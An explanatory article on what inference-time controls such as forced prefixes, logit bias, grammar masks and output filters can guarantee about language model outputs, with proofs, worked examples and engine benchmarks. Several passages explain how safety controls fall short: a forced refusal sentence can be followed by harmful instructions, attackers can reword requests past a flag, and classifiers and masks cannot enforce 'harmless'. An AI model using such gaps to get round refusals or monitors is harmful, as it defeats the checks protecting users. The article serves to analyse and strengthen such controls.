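# What inference-time controls can guarantee about the outputs of language models

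## What is an inference-time control, and what kinds of claim can be made for it?

An inference-time control acts on a language model's output while the model is writing it, or just afterwards. Inference means running a trained model. The control doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a prompt. Developers use these controls to get replies in a format that other software can read, to keep certain words out, or to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

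Suppose a developer runs a chatbot behind a program that flags suspicious requests. When a request is flagged, the developer's software writes the first sentence of the reply, "I cannot help with that.", and the model writes the rest. This guarantees that the reply starts with a refusal, but not that the rest of it will also refuse. Understanding why requires knowing how a model produces text.

### Writing one token at a time

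A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the program draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

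Write x for the prompt and y1, y2, …, yn for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product with one factor per token, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, set out in their survey of generation methods:

P(y1 … yn | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × … × p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an early token can shift the odds of everything that follows, but it does not determine what follows. The formula that produces the probabilities never yields exactly zero, so plain sampling rules out no reply, however unlikely. For developers who need a fixed format, this means that generation "does not provide guarantees on the output's structure" (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*). Some systems always take the most probable token instead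 of drawing at random. That makes the output more repeatable, but the weights still determine which token is most probable.

### Where a control can step in

A control can change the probabilities before the sampling program draws a token. The strictest version is a mask, a list of the tokens that may come next; every other token gets probability zero. In the loop Geng and colleagues describe, the program works out the mask from the text so far, gets the model's scores, applies the mask to them, samples a token, appends it, and repeats. Using this method to make text fit a pattern or grammar is known as constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates why the list has to change at every step. If the output must be a data record with one field, "value", holding a number, an opening brace is legal as the first token but not after the text has reached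 the letters "val" inside the field's name.

A milder version adds a positive or negative number to a token's score. Adding b multiplies the token's odds by e to the power b, so subtracting 100 makes an ordinary token extremely unlikely but not impossible. OpenAI lets developers set this number between −100 and 100, and says on its help page that −100 "strongly discourages" a token. It also warns that a word can still appear with different capital letters or be spelled out through other tokens, so banning the token "time" does not rule out the word. Other methods adjust the scores using a second model that rates how toxic or useful the text is becoming. Welleck and colleagues call this controlled generation, and reserve the word "constrained" for methods that strictly enforce a formal condition.

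The developer in the example uses a third device, a forced prefix, also called a prefill. The software supplies the opening tokens of the reply, and sampling starts after them. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older Anthropic guide, describes how the developer puts text into the slot for the model's reply and the model continues it. Not every model accepts a prefill. LiteLLM, a library that connects software to many vendors' models, has a function for checking whether a given model does, which is documented in *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*.

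Other controls act on a finished draft. A filter or checker inspects the draft and either releases or blocks it, and a retry loop discards a failed draft and requests another. Some filters also check the request before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes safety classifiers, separate from the model's own text, that can decline a request; the developer's software then receives the stop reason "refusal". Welleck and colleagues point out that retrying is not guaranteed to end, since the model may never write a draft that passes. A practical system therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as a fixed message, to send when it reaches that limit.

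Several of these devices could produce the developer's refusal sentence. A mask that allows exactly one token at each of the opening steps has the same effect as a forced prefix. A filter could discard every draft that opens differently. Both guarantee that any output returned opens with the sentence. Adding a large bonus to the scores of the right tokens would nearly always work, but would not guarantee it.

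### Three kinds of claim

A guarantee by construction is a claim about outputs that would stay true even with the worst possible model. One example is "Every reply to a flagged request begins with the refusal sentence," which holds because the software, not the model, writes that sentence.

A conditional guarantee is a proved claim that holds only if stated assumptions hold. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 flagged requests at random, gets one reply to each, and finds no harmful text after the refusal in any of them. If the true rate of harmful continuations were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that future requests come from the same population as the sample, that the model stays the same, and that the replies were judged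 correctly. An attacker who words requests to get past the refusal breaks the first assumption. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes the general point that a small average error does not limit the loss when an adversary picks the cases.

A behavioural claim describes what a model tends to write, for example "after refusing, the model normally stops." Tests can strongly support such a claim, and it may be true of every reply anyone has seen. It can still fail with the next version of the model, an odd prompt or a persistent user.

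Instructions and training support claims of this last kind, even about the opening words. If the developer had only prompted the model to begin with the refusal sentence, later text could override the instruction or the model could fail to follow it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, makes this objection to systems that ask a model to police itself. Penalties during training can steer a model towards a rule, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that they do not guarantee that future outputs will follow it. For structured output, OpenAI trained a model to follow schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the fields and types an output must have, and then added a mask because "model behavior is inherently non-deterministic".

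The worst-possible-model test has a formal counterpart in program verification. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the software through which an AI agent acts on files, networks or accounts. The proof replaces the AI with a "havoc oracle", a procedure that may return any action, and shows that the software keeps to its policy whichever action is returned. The paper also ranks guarantees in three levels: empirical guarantees cover the inputs that someone has tested, distributional guarantees cover an assumed distribution of inputs, and universal guarantees cover every action the AI could emit. These levels correspond roughly to behavioural claims, conditional guarantees and guarantees by construction. However, Moon and Varshney place some training methods on the middle level "when their assumptions hold", and without a proof those would count here as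 behavioural.

Even their universal guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the software they checked. Guarantees by construction always depend on assumptions of this sort. For example, the refusal sentence appears every time only if the developer's code inserts it on every route a flagged request can take and the user's screen shows it. An engineer can check these assumptions by reading the code, because they concern ordinary software, whereas nobody can tell what a model will write next by reading its weights.

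Applied to the controls above, and supposing that the enforcing code works, the test gives these results:

| Control | True even of the worst possible model | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | No token outside the list appears | Which allowed tokens appear, and what they mean together |
| Changed score | Nothing about the text, if the change is finite | Whether the token appears |
| Forced prefix | The reply opens with the chosen tokens | Everything after them |
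| Filter | No draft that the filter rejected goes out | Whether harmful drafts get past the filter |
| Retry with a limit and a fixed message | Whatever goes out has passed the check or is the fixed message | How often users get the fixed message, and whether the check is a good one |

### The refusal sentence, worked through

Let y1 to yk now stand for the tokens of "I cannot help with that." Left to itself, the model would open its reply with them with probability p(y1 | x) × … × p(yk | x, y1, …, yk−1), which might be close to 1 for one request and close to 0 for another. The forced prefix takes those k factors out of the calculation:

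P(the reply begins with y1 … yk | x) = 1

Suppose the model then continues with tokens z1 to zm. The probability of that continuation is

p(z1 | x, y1 … yk) × p(z2 | x, y1 … yk, z1) × … × p(zm | x, y1 … yk, z1 … zm−1)

and the probability that the rest of the reply is harmless is the sum of such products over every harmless continuation. Each number in the sum comes from the model. The developer has chosen the words that the model continues from, and that may help a great deal if training has taught the model to stop after a refusal. How often it does help is something to measure.

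The worst possible model would, with probability 1, follow the forced sentence with "That is the official answer. Here is how you do it," and then give accurate instructions. The reply still begins with y1 to yk, as guaranteed, but the probability that the rest is harmless is 0.

So the control guarantees that the reply starts with a refusal, but not that the whole reply is one, because the rest of it may not decline. Whether the reply is harmless is a separate question. A reply can open with the refusal and then give sound safety advice, which makes it harmless but not much of a refusal. It can also decline throughout and do harm, for example when a parent whose child has swallowed some pills asks about the fatal dose and trips the flag. Amer and colleagues argue that safety assessments should count withheld warnings and remedies, and that nobody should assume that erring toward blocking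 more is harmless.

The developer could guarantee the second claim by also ending the reply after the forced sentence. The whole reply would then be fixed text, and the language model would write none of it, so it could not make the claim false. But anyone whose request was wrongly flagged would get only those five words.

The guarantee covers only requests that the flagging program catches. If that program is a trained classifier, as it probably is, then "every dangerous request gets a reply that opens with a refusal" is a behavioural claim about the classifier.

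### Relying on the claim

Confusing these claims causes practical problems. A developer who counts refusals by looking for the opening sentence will record a refusal rate of 100% on flagged requests, even with the worst possible model, because the developer's own code produces that sentence.

An auditor needs different evidence for each claim. For the opening sentence, the auditor inspects the code to check that it runs on every route and whether anyone has changed it since the last inspection. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), which deals with auditable AI agents in companies, locates its guarantees in the code that enforces the rules, "not in the model or the prompt". For harmlessness, the auditor needs sampled replies, a standard for judging them, and a fresh sample whenever the model changes. Changing the model can also remove the control. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for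 7 October 2026, a request that uses a prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, so a developer who moves to it from an older model may have to find another way to produce the refusal sentence.

Shkolnikov gives an example of such a mixed claim. In his system, a fixed program decides which outside actions may run, and he says its limits are proved. He writes of the same system's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, "We can measure but not prove".

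For a regulator, the distinction affects how to write a rule. Amer and colleagues show that a regulator can exactly enforce a rule against listed phrasings, because a simple program can check any text for them. Inspecting outputs cannot, in general, exactly enforce a rule against text with a certain meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a rule as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. A rule that only required every reply to a flagged request to open with a refusal would be easy to enforce, but even the worst possible model would comply with it.

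## Why do forced tokens and grammar masks hold whatever the model does?

A model affects its output only through the scores it gives to tokens. If a mask sets a token's probability to zero, that token can't be chosen whatever its score, and if only one token is left, it is always chosen. So forced tokens and masks work even on the worst possible model. This reasoning covers only single tokens, and a claim about a whole output, such as "this is a complete record that fits the schema", needs a further argument.

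### From schema to sampled token

Take again OpenAI's example of a record with exactly one field, "value", holding a number. Before the model writes anything, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid string and no others. Leaving aside optional spaces and exponents, the grammar is short:

- record: `{"value":`, then a number, then `}`
- number: an optional minus sign, a whole part, and an optional fraction
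- whole part: `0`, or a digit from 1 to 9 followed by any number of digits
- fraction: a point followed by at least one digit

So `{"value":42}` and `{"value":-0.5}` are valid, and `{"value":"forty-two"}` is not. In 2024 OpenAI needed up to ten seconds to convert a typical schema on its first use and up to a minute for a complex one. It then stored the result for later requests.

While the model writes, a program called a parser tracks the text's position in the grammar. The parser uses this position, called its state, to compute each mask. The software discards the scores of tokens outside the mask and rescales the rest into probabilities that add up to 1. After the sampling program draws a token, the parser reads the token's characters and updates its state.

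Suppose the sampling program draws `{"`, `val`, `ue`, `":`, `42` and `}` in turn. The mask then changes like this:

| Text so far | Some tokens the mask allows | Some tokens it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{`, `{"` | `Sure`, `[`, `42`, the end marker |
| `{"` | `v`, `val`, `value` | `{`, `name`, `}` |
| `{"val` | `u`, `ue` | `{`, `"`, `id` |
| `{"value` | `"`, `":` | `s`, `}` |
| `{"value":` | `-`, `0`, `4`, `42` | `"`, `true`, `}` |
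| `{"value":42` | `0`, `7`, `.`, `}` | `-`, `"`, the end marker |
| `{"value":42}` | the end marker | everything else |

The rescaling is simple arithmetic. Say that after `{"value":` the model would much rather write the number in words, and gives probability 0.90 to a quotation mark, 0.06 to `42`, 0.03 to `4` and 0.01 to `-`. The mask removes the quotation mark. The other three add up to 0.10, so dividing each by 0.10 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the general rule in terms of the scores. If A is the set of allowed tokens and s(v) is the score of token v, then

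q(v) = e^s(v) / (sum of e^s(w) over all w in A) if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

The quotation mark could not be chosen, even though the model gave it a 90% probability. Rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens can distort which valid output the model writes, but it can't make an invalid one possible.

### Why nested data needs a stack

For a schema this simple, the whole grammar fits into a regular expression, a pattern that combines sequence, choice and repetition:

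`\{"value":-?(0|[1-9][0-9]*)(\.[0-9]+)?\}`

In a regular expression, a question mark makes the item before it optional, a bar means "or", a star allows any number of repeats, a plus requires at least one, and a backslash marks the next character as literal. A finite automaton can check text against any regular expression. It has a fixed number of states and reads one character at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and that character. The text matches the expression if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

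This stops working when records can contain other records to any depth. OpenAI's example is a description of a user interface in which every component has a list of children, which are components with children of their own. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket, and a finite automaton can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. Suppose it has N states and reads N opening brackets. Counting the start, that makes N + 1 points in the text, so it must have been in the same state at two of them, say after i brackets and after j brackets, where i and j differ. From then on it treats the two texts the same way. If it accepts i closing brackets after i opening ones, as it should, it also accepts them after j opening ones, which is invalid.

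A context-free grammar avoids this limit with rules that refer to themselves. For example, a list is an opening bracket, some items and a closing bracket, and an item is a number or a list. Such a grammar is checked by a pushdown automaton, which has states and a stack. It puts a symbol on the stack at each opening bracket and takes one off at each closing bracket. If a developer caps the depth, a finite automaton is enough, with a separate set of states for each level. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) reports that decoding software usually uses regular expressions to define the small units, such as a number or a quoted string, and a context-free grammar to define how the units fit together.

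Different grammars can describe the same set of strings. Alpay and Senturk prove that such grammars produce the same mask, since the mask depends only on which strings are valid. The choice of grammar can still affect the amount of work involved. For example, two equivalent grammars for a run of a's followed by equally many b's compile into machines with 8 and 15 control states.

### The proof

Call a text completable if adding something to it, or nothing, would make it valid. `{"val` is completable, and `{"name` is not. A correct mask follows two rules:

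- Token rule: it allows an ordinary token only if the text is still completable with that token's characters added.
- End rule: it allows the end marker only if the text is already valid.

Every output that finishes with the end marker is guaranteed to be valid, for any model and any prompt. The proof is by induction on the number of tokens.

**Start.** Before the first token, the text is empty. The empty text is completable as long as the grammar generates at least one string.

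For the induction step, suppose the text is completable after t tokens. The sampling program never draws a token whose probability is zero, so the mask must have allowed token t + 1. By the token rule, the text is still completable after t + 1 tokens. By induction, it is completable after any number of tokens.

The mask allows the end marker only when the text so far is valid, and the sampling program can draw only tokens that the mask allows. Any output that finishes with the end marker is therefore valid.

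Alpay and Senturk prove this result for context-free grammars. Their proof holds for any scores the model gives to tokens, so it doesn't depend on the model's weights, its training or the prompt. The result therefore still holds when a user's prompt changes the scores to favor breaking the format.

The end rule alone is enough to make every finished output valid. The token rule keeps the text from reaching a point where no continuation could make it valid. Without it, the sampling program could write `{"name`, and then the end marker would never be allowed, whatever the model added.

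The same argument covers the forced refusal, where the valid strings are all texts that open with "I cannot help with that." At the start, the mask allows only tokens that help spell out that sentence. Once the sentence is complete, every continuation is valid, including a harmful one, so the mask allows every token.

### What the proof takes for granted

**The grammar is correct.** The mask enforces the grammar, so wherever the grammar differs from the schema, the output follows the grammar. The two can differ because JSON Schema is a large language and most software supports only part of it. OpenAI's developer guide to Structured Outputs lists the supported part, and the service returns an error if a schema goes beyond it. That is sensible, because software that silently skipped the unsupported rules would allow output that breaks them. The developer's program also has to expect the same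 fields and types as the schema, and the guide suggests automatic checks that flag when only one of them has been edited.

**The software translates tokens into characters correctly.** Grammars describe characters, and tokens don't always line up with a grammar's units. The token `":` in the example closes the field's name and also adds the colon. According to *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026), a token may match one unit of the grammar, several units, the beginning of a unit, or a stretch that crosses from one unit into the next. The same characters can also come from different tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening brackets in a row, which a model might write as one, two or three tokens. That project had converted its grammar into rules about tokens, and it avoided the ambiguity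 by putting extra spaces between the brackets, a fix the paper calls unprincipled. A translation error breaks the guarantee if it lets through characters that the grammar forbids. If it only blocks a legitimate sequence of tokens, the output stays valid but may get worse.

**The mask should never be empty.** When a text is not yet valid but can still be completed, at least one next character leads towards a valid string. A vocabulary that has every single character as a token therefore always contains a token that the mask can allow. A vocabulary with gaps may not, for instance if a field's name contains a rare symbol. The mask can also be empty because the software checks only the model's highest-ranked tokens, say the top 50, and the grammar allows none of them. Collura and colleagues avoid this by adding tokens that the automaton proposes to the ones that the model ranks highest. If the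 mask is empty, the software can report an error, which keeps the guarantee, or continue without a mask, which breaks it.

**The output must end normally.** The proof covers only outputs that finish with the end marker. If a length limit stops the model at `{"value":4`, the text could still be completed into a valid output, but it is not valid as it stands. Providers list cut-off replies and refusals as exceptions for this reason.

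### Why the output may never finish

In the example grammar, another digit is always legal after `{"value":4`, so the worst possible model can output 4s forever. It never completes the text, even though a valid completion exists at every step.

It doesn't help that a model's probabilities are never exactly zero. If the chance of closing the record stayed above some fixed number at every step, the record would close sooner or later with probability 1. But the chance can shrink. Suppose it is 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the next, then 1/16, and so on. The probability of never closing is then

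(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2.

So half of all attempts would run for ever, even though the model could have stopped at any step.

OpenAI documents a case of this in the same guide. JSON mode is an older feature that aims at valid JSON without a particular schema. OpenAI tells developers always to ask for JSON in the prompt as well, because otherwise the model "may generate an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. A JSON mask would be expected to behave this way, because JSON permits any number of spaces and line breaks between its parts and before its first bracket. A model not told to write JSON will probably start to reply in ordinary sentences, but the mask blocks the letters it would start with. Of the remaining tokens, a space or a line break may be the most probable. Adding one leaves the parser in the same state, so the same choice recurs.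 OpenAI's safeguard is to return an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation. This makes the loop less likely by changing what the model tends to write, so it supports a behavioural claim and not a guarantee.

One way to guarantee that the output ends is to write a grammar that limits the length of valid strings. If the number in the example may have at most ten digits and the grammar permits no spaces, the end marker eventually becomes the only token allowed, assuming every other token adds at least one character. OpenAI's supported rules include limits on the number of items in a list, which help in the same way, but a list of five items can still be endless if one item has no length limit.

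Another way is to have the mask count the tokens left before the limit. Suppose the text so far is `{"value":` and the limit leaves room for two more tokens besides the end marker. The mask allows `4`, because one closing bracket then finishes the record. It blocks the minus sign, which is legal JSON but would need a digit and a bracket after it, making three tokens. Kato and Tarashima built a mask of this kind, which estimates at each step the fewest tokens that could finish the record and blocks any token that would leave too little room.

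They tested the counting mask on 100 tasks, limiting each output to 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. With three existing mask engines, between 1% and 36% of the outputs were valid JSON, depending on the engine, the model and the sampling method. The main cause of invalid output was again whitespace, which the models added to make the records readable. Asking for compact output in the prompt helped a little in some settings and hurt in others. With the counting mask, every output was valid, but many were wrong. A mask can force a model to finish within the limit before it has included everything the answer needs. With the simplest sampling method, only 21% of one model's records and 2% of the other's matched the reference answer.

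Collura and colleagues extended the idea to all context-free grammars and proved that it works. For each position in the grammar, their decoder stores a distance, which is the number of tokens in some known route to a valid ending. With K tokens left, it accepts a token only if the distance afterwards is at most K − 1. The proof is another induction. If a route of at most K tokens exists now, its first token is always among the candidates, and taking that token leaves a route of at most K − 1. When no tokens are left, the distance is zero, so the text is valid. The proof assumes that a route within the limit exists at the start. If the decoder can't find one, it reports that instead of returning an invalid output.

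In their tests, every output from this decoder was valid, whether it was JSON, a database query or a logical formula. Four ordinary mask engines produced valid JSON in 88% to 96% of cases with a limit of 120 tokens. The decoder's distances must be computed in advance, once per grammar, which took 3 hours and 40 minutes for the database query language.

The paper reports that raising the limit from 120 to 4,096 tokens did little to increase the share of outputs that fit the schema, even where all the outputs had become valid JSON. It attributes this to engines that keep opening new structures and never close them. That explanation looks doubtful, because a text that parses as JSON has closed all its structures. If it still doesn't fit the schema, a likelier cause is that the grammar in force was not an exact translation of the schema.

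### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Computer security researchers had worked out the limits of this kind of control long before language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and many of the protections in operating systems work this way. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy has three features:

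- It judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a partial run breaks the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy with these features is a prefix-checkable property. Computer scientists call it a safety property, though the term has nothing to do with harm. One of Schneider's examples is "The program sends no message after it has read a file", and an example for text would be "the reply never contains a telephone number".

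Many reasonable policies fail the test. To check that secret data doesn't influence what outsiders see, we would need to know how the output would have differed with other data, which a single run doesn't show. Similarly, a single reply can't show whether a chatbot would have answered a customer differently under another name. Policies that require something to happen eventually also fail. Schneider's monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller serve the customer, because the seller can simply do nothing.

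Putting a deadline on a promise makes it enforceable only if the monitor controls what the deadline counts. A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce "nobody waits more than a given number of seconds", even though the promise is prefix-checkable, because time keeps passing after the program halts. It can enforce the same limit counted in program steps, because halting the program stops the count. Token limits are like step limits because the software decides whether there will be another token, so it can always keep a reply under 500 tokens.

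A mask differs slightly from Schneider's monitors because it makes the sampling program choose another token instead of halting it. Schneider judged this kind of substitution "not materially different". Substitution also requires an acceptable alternative, so the mask must allow at least one token.

His result explains why constrained decoding guarantees that the text can still be completed, not that it is complete. "The text is completable" is prefix-checkable because once the output starts with `{"name`, no continuation can make it valid. "The text is complete" is not prefix-checkable, because `{"value":4` fails the test but passes once the closing bracket is added. A monitor that required a complete record at every step would have to block the opening bracket.

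Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also insert and suppress actions, which they call edit automata. Such a monitor holds back the program's actions while the program runs as if they had gone through, and releases them only when they form a valid sequence. This lets the monitor enforce some policies that aren't prefix-checkable, such as a rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record.

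If a program's runs always end, an edit automaton can enforce any policy on it, provided that an algorithm can decide whether a finished run complies and that doing nothing counts as compliance. Replies from language models always end, if only because of the length limit. So software that holds back a whole draft and checks it before release can enforce any rule about the draft that an algorithm can decide, including "the record is complete", as long as the software is sometimes allowed to release nothing.

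The monitor loses this power when it can't hold actions back. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the answer, and then undo the sending. A chatbot that shows its reply word by word as the model writes it has the same problem. The software can stop the rest of the reply but can't take back words the reader has already seen, so it has roughly the powers of Schneider's monitors.

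Enforcing a policy is also of little use if the monitor disrupts compliant behaviour. A good monitor should be sound, meaning that everything it lets out complies, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs unchanged. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Edit Automata* (2003) points out that a monitor that ignores transparency can enforce any policy by always producing the same output, "but often not in a useful manner". The developer who ends every flagged reply after the five words of refusal has built such a monitor.

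### Why there is no mask for "harmful" or "true"

Prefix-checkability is necessary for a halting monitor to enforce a policy, but it isn't enough. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives two further requirements. The monitor must be able to prevent any step that would break the policy, and some program must be able to determine whether each step is allowed, given everything that has happened so far, and always reach an answer. The software that runs a language model easily meets the first requirement because it chooses every token, but the second is difficult to meet.

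A program can always work out whether a text can still be completed to fit a context-free grammar, which is why masks for JSON exist. Some other precise rules can't be checked this way by any program. For example, a mask that allowed only computer programs that eventually stop running would have to solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can.

"Harmful" fails for a different reason, which is that nobody has a list or rule that sorts every reply into harmful and harmless. People disagree about cases, and the same sentence about a fatal dose can help a poisoner or a worried parent. Such a list could exist in principle, because replies have a maximum length and so there are finitely many of them. Harm is also prefix-checkable in one sense, since once a reply contains working instructions for a poison, nothing the model adds will remove them. A developer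 can train a classifier, which outputs a label for any text, and build a mask from those labels. The mask would then guarantee only that every output passed the classifier, and some of those outputs could still be harmful.

A classifier used in a mask would also have to judge unfinished text. "To make the gas, mix" could lead to a recipe for a weapon or a school experiment. Blocking the phrase would also block the experiment, so a mask that allows the experiment has to block the weapon recipe at a later token.

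Truth is harder still to enforce, because the text alone often doesn't determine whether a statement is true. The same sentence, "The clinic is open today", can be true on Friday and false on Sunday. *Edit Automata* lists this among the situations in which monitors fail, because the policy depends on something outside the sequence of actions that the monitor can see. A developer could give the software a table of opening hours and allow only sentences that match it, but the mask would then enforce agreement with the table, and somebody would have to keep the table correct. Unfinished text is also a problem, because a reply that begins with the false statement "The earth is flat" may continue with "is what some people believed".

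### Banning a token and banning a word

Even a simple rule about words can go wrong if the software applies it to tokens. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page on token scores used the story opening "Once upon a" as an example. It subtracted 100 from the scores of two tokens, "time" with and without a leading space, and showed one result, in which the model continued with "midnight dreary". The page said the word "time" was "nowhere to be found" because the setting had effectively banned the token. The current version warns that the word can still appear in other forms.

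The page's second example shows how easy it is to miss a token. To keep the word "pot" out of recipes, the earlier version penalised only the token for "pot" without a leading space. In the middle of a sentence the word normally follows a space, and "pot" with a leading space is a different token. The current version penalises both.

Other developers had the same problem with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes a story-writing program whose users could ban words. For each banned word, the software searched the model's vocabulary for every single-token form, ignoring case. For "time", such a search finds "Time" and "TIME" but misses spellings that use several tokens.

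A word of n letters can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each gap between letters is either cut or not. For "time" that makes eight: the whole word, `t` + `ime`, `ti` + `me`, `tim` + `e`, and four ways with three or four pieces. If the vocabulary contains all the pieces, banning the token "time" still leaves seven ways to write the word. Banning the pieces as well would stop the model from writing most of English. OpenAI gives a milder warning that penalising part of a word can affect other words that share the token.

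A mask that works on characters solves the problem. It only has to track how many of the first letters of "time" the text currently ends with, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and block any token whose characters would complete the word. After "tim" it blocks `e`, and after "ti" it blocks `me`. The rule applies to the resulting string, so it works however the model splits the word into tokens. "The text never contains these four letters in a row" is prefix-checkable and easy to decide, so the guarantee holds by construction.

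However, the guarantee applies only to the string of letters "time". This mask also blocks "sometimes", "sentiment" and "centimetre", unless the developer adds a rule about where words begin and end. And it lets through "t1me", "t i m e" and the German word "Zeit". Schneider described the same difficulty for programs. A rule against sending messages works only if its definition covers every way the program can send one, including obscure ones. A developer banning four letters can at least list the capitals and the obvious misspellings, but nobody can list all the ways of explaining how to make a poison.

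## Do real decoding engines enforce what they promise?

Most developers rely on a decoding engine to translate the schema into a grammar and compute the masks. The proof that masks work whatever the model does assumes that this translation is correct, but engines often get it wrong.

Let S be the set of texts that fit the schema, and G the set of texts that the engine's grammar allows. A correct mask guarantees that every finished output is in G, but the user wants it to be in S. Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if G contains texts outside S, because invalid output can then get through. They call it over-constrained if S contains texts outside G, because the engine then blocks valid output. An engine can make both errors on the same schema. For finished outputs,

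P(output fits the schema) = 1 − P(output is in G but not in S)

If G contains nothing outside S, the last term is zero for every model. Otherwise its size depends on what the model tends to write.

### Why schemas are hard to translate

A validator checks a complete JSON record against a schema. A mask has to enforce the same rules from left to right as the record is generated, and some of them are hard to express in a grammar. The keyword `uniqueItems` forbids repeats in a list, so the engine would have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. `allOf` requires a text to match several schemas at once, and the overlap of two context-free languages isn't always context-free.

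JSON allows the fields of a record in any order, so the engine has to keep track of which ones the model has already written. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some schemas with k required fields, a finite automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states, which is over a million for 20 fields. A context-free grammar also grows exponentially. Engines commonly avoid this growth by fixing the order, which deliberately over-constrains the output.

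Requiring a fixed field order can reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues tested two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. One got 37% of function calls right with a fixed order and 82% with a free order. The other went from 73% to 82%. Every output fitted the schema in all four cases. The test did not include models that write one token at a time, which may lose less accuracy.

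### Ten thousand schemas and six engines

JSONSchemaBench, the benchmark that Geng and colleagues built, contains 9,558 real schemas from public code on GitHub, function definitions, configuration files and other sources. They used most of it to test four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the structured-output services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The versions with known release dates came out in late 2024. The paper defines three kinds of coverage:

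- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the engine produced valid output in the experiment.
- True coverage is the share for which the grammar allows exactly the texts that fit the schema, so that G = S.

A guarantee requires true coverage, but testing can't establish it because a schema usually allows infinitely many texts. The paper instead reports a compliance rate, which is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. This measures how often an engine produces valid output when it accepts a schema.

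For the open engines, the experiment used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and always took the most probable allowed token. Each schema got one attempt, with 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and 40 more to write the output. The table gives results for an easy set of function definitions and for the hard GitHub set, whose schemas have 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Easy set: accepted | Easy set: compliance rate | Hard set: accepted | Hard set: compliance rate |
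|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 100% | under 1% | not reported |

All the engines look dependable on the easy set, but so does the model without a mask, at 90% compliance. The engines differ on the hard set, where OpenAI accepted 9% of the schemas and complied with all of those, while the open engines accepted 47% to 69% and complied with 6% to 69% of those.

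These rates count time-outs as well as invalid outputs. Time-outs explain most of Outlines' failures, since it needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for common features such as limits on the length of a list. A time-out leaves the user with no output, which is a different problem from an invalid record that looks valid. OpenAI's 100% is based on only about 110 outputs (9% of the 1,240 hard schemas, with one output each). If 2% of such outputs were invalid, a test of that size would still find none about one time in ten. OpenAI's service also ran its own model, so comparing it directly with the open engines is unfair.

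The compliance rate is therefore evidence for a behavioural claim about one engine and one model used together. If the model follows schemas well on its own, the rate can be high even when the grammar doesn't enforce them.

### Testing the mask without a model

Geng and colleagues also tested the engines without a model. They used the official JSON Schema test suite for validators, in which each case has a schema and some texts labelled valid or invalid. They split each text into tokens and fed them to the engine one at a time, as if a model had chosen them. An engine passed a case only if it allowed every valid text and blocked every invalid one. This is close to testing the engine with the worst possible model, because a model could write any invalid text that the mask lets through.

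The suite has 45 categories, roughly one for each keyword. After removing tests that depend on optional features or outside files, the researchers ran 43. They counted the categories in which each kind of failure happened at least once:

| Engine | Could not process a schema | Let invalid output through | Blocked valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Outlines | 42 | 8 | 16 |
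| llama.cpp | 37 | 7 | 18 |
| Guidance | 25 | 1 | 7 |

XGrammar processed nearly everything and let invalid output through in 38 categories, compared with one for Guidance. Guidance passed every test in 13 categories, XGrammar and llama.cpp in one each, and Outlines in none.

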